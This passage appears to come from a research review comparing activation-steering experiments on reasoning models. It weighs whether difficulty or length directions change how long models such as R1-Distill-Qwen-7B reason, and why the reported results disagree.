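At levels 3 and 3.5, the answers became shorter when they should have become longer. At level 4, they shrank by 15% instead of the expected 5% or so. The model doesn't normally give up on problems with these ratings, though it may well do so on very hard ones.

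A simpler explanation is that the change disturbs the output directly. The last layer comes just before the model chooses its next token, so rescaling eight of its heads throughout an answer could easily change the style or make the model stop sooner. If a higher difficulty rating were making the model give up, its accuracy should fall, and lowering the rating should make its answers longer. Rescaling eight other heads would test whether the choice of heads matters.

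### Large changes in reasoning length

Sheng and colleagues built their direction from the five difficulty levels of the MATH dataset. For each level, they averaged the model's hidden states at the marker that opens its reasoning. They then subtracted the level 1 average from each of the averages for levels 2 to 5 and took the mean of the four differences. They added this vector, multiplied by a strength λ, at every layer and token position.

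The table shows the effect on two benchmarks. In the LiveCodeBench task, the model works out what a program does when it runs. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options.

| Model and benchmark | Tokens at λ = −0.2 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | Accuracy at the same three strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, LiveCodeBench | 281 | 1,626 | 4,688 | 62%, 79%, 81% |
| QwQ-32B, LiveCodeBench | 1,054 | 1,682 | 2,927 | 94%, 99%, 98% |
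| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA | 1,022 | 6,998 | 8,380 | 6%, 34%, 40% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GPQA | 886 | 6,366 | 5,137 | 15%, 51%, 50% |

These effects are far too large to be due to chance, and in most of the models reasoning length rises steadily with λ. In the 14B model, however, steering in either direction shortens reasoning on GPQA. On three mathematics benchmarks, moderate positive steering raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

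Strong negative steering seems to do more than make the model treat a question as easy. The 7B model scored 6% on GPQA, well below the 25% it would get by guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that models plan the length of their reasoning in advance and store the plan along this direction. They report no control with random directions. The results of *VERS* make it unlikely that random directions would change length this much, but *VERS* steered at only about 36 points in each answer, a much gentler intervention than theirs.

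A bigger problem for the claim about planning is that steering continues while the model writes. Sheng and colleagues found that negative steering raises the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning, and positive steering lowers it. The vector could therefore control length by changing the chance of stopping at each token, without any plan made at the start. They argue that steering has a deeper effect because it also changes the scores of words such as "Wait", which often introduce a recheck. But the reported increase in the model's raw score for "Wait" at λ = 0.2 is about 0.00000009, which is far too small to matter.

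One example suggests that steering affects how often the model checks its work. When asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the unsteered 32B model groups the numbers into 50 pairs that each make −1, gets −50, and then confirms the answer by other methods, using 2,253 tokens in total. The steered model pairs the numbers once and stops. Steering along a direction for confidence could have the same effect.

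### Two tests that found no effect on length

In a preregistered test, Ishraq and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-4B along the direction found by a probe trained to predict how long the model reasons. At layer 15, about halfway through the model, they shifted the hidden state of every prompt token by two standard deviations along this direction, then let the model answer without further steering. The model answered each of 60 problems twice per condition. The table gives changes in the natural logarithm of the token count, with 95% confidence intervals.

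| Push | Change in reasoning length | Change in later probes' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Towards longer reasoning | −0.003 (−0.114 to +0.111) | +0.187 |
| Towards shorter reasoning | −0.004 (−0.122 to +0.113) | −0.186 |
| Random direction | +0.062 (−0.047 to +0.167) | +0.012 |

The push towards longer reasoning made the later probes predict about 21% more tokens, but the model wrote no more. If actual length had followed the predictions, lengths under the two opposite pushes would have differed by 0.26 to 0.37, or about 30% to 45%. The observed difference was 0.001, with an interval from −0.099 to 0.111. The test rules out an effect of the predicted size, but not a difference of about 10% in either direction.

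Ishraq and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one model, layer, direction and dose. Their probe also reads information spread over many directions. When they restricted it to the single direction along which the hidden states vary most, its correlation with reasoning length was 0.45, compared with 0.75 for the top 20 directions. If the model uses many of these directions together, pushing along one may leave most of the model's estimate unchanged.

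Gjølbye and colleagues steered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the models Sheng and colleagues used. They pushed its hidden states at one layer along a difficulty probe's direction throughout the reasoning, by up to three standard deviations either way. On programming problems, the average length stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens, and random and perpendicular directions gave similar results. With no push, the three sets of runs averaged 39,279, 40,531 and 38,894 tokens, so random variation alone can explain differences of this size.

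However, Gjølbye and colleagues removed the linear effect of reasoning length from both the hidden states and the difficulty scores before they trained the probe. They did this to study the path of the hidden states separately from its length. A direction found this way is unlikely to control length, so the null result is weak evidence about the vector that Sheng's group used.

They also tried erasing difficulty from hidden states saved on programming problems. Removing three directions in turn cut the probe's R² from 0.215 to 0.012, but harder problems still had more direct paths after adjustment for length, and the correlation stayed at 0.48. They see this as evidence against a causal role for the difficulty direction. However, they did not erase the directions from the running model, so its behaviour could not have changed. Removing three directions out of thousands was also unlikely to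 change a path's overall shape.

### What could explain the disagreement

The three experiments on reasoning length differ in almost every respect:

| | Sheng and colleagues | Ishraq and colleagues | Gjølbye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | Average of hard minus easy questions | Weights of a length probe | Weights of a difficulty probe, with length removed |
| Layers | All | One | One |
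| Tokens | All | Prompt only | Reasoning only |
| Random-direction control | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on length | Up to severalfold | None found | None found |

The source of the direction may matter a great deal. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions between two extremes, a difference of averages like that of Sheng's group and a direction adjusted to separate the classes as cleanly as possible:

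w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_1 − μ_0)

Here μ_1 and μ_0 are the average hidden states of the two classes, Σ describes how hidden states vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the plain difference of averages, and a small one adjusts more for variation within the classes. λ doesn't set the steering strength. The experiments tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and scaled every push to have the same side effect on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference of averages as the best direction for probing was.

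For example, suppose one number in the hidden state is difficulty plus noise, and a second number is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The difference between the hard and easy averages is (1, 0), because the noise averages out. A push of length 1 along the probe's weights raises the first number by 0.71, lowers the second by 0.71, and raises the probe's output by 1.41. A push of length 1 along the difference of averages raises both the first number and the probe's output by 1. If the model uses only the first number, the push along the probe's weights affects the model less, even though it changes the probe's output more.

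*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a probe of Llama-3.1-70B separated two kinds of reasoning step with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.945 for the difference of averages. But the difference of averages suppressed tool use more. With vectors of equal length, average use was 0.235 with the difference of averages and 1.235 with the probe's direction.

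This can't be the whole explanation, because Lugoloobi and Russell changed their model's behaviour by steering along a probe's weights. How strongly and where a model is steered probably matter too. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has 28 layers, and each layer passes on what the earlier ones added. If the vector were the same at every layer, a strength of 0.2 would add up to 5.6 times the average gap between hard and easy questions by the last layer. The vectors are smaller in early layers, so the real total is lower, but it could still take the hidden states well outside their normal range. Ishraq and colleagues steered only once, before the model began to answer, so their experiment is a better test of a plan stored in the prompt but would miss a mechanism that acts while the model writes.

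Researchers could separate these explanations by steering R1-Distill-Qwen-7B along both kinds of direction, first on the prompt alone and then throughout the answer. They would scale the pushes to produce equal side effects and test random directions for comparison. If adding the difference of averages to the prompt alone changed the answer's length, that would support the idea that the model plans length in advance. If it changed the length only when added during writing, the direction would more likely control when the model stops.

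Hard and easy MATH problems also differ in topic and wording, so even a clear effect from the prompt wouldn't prove that the direction represents difficulty. Computing the direction from the near-identical pairs in MATH-Perturb would reduce those differences.
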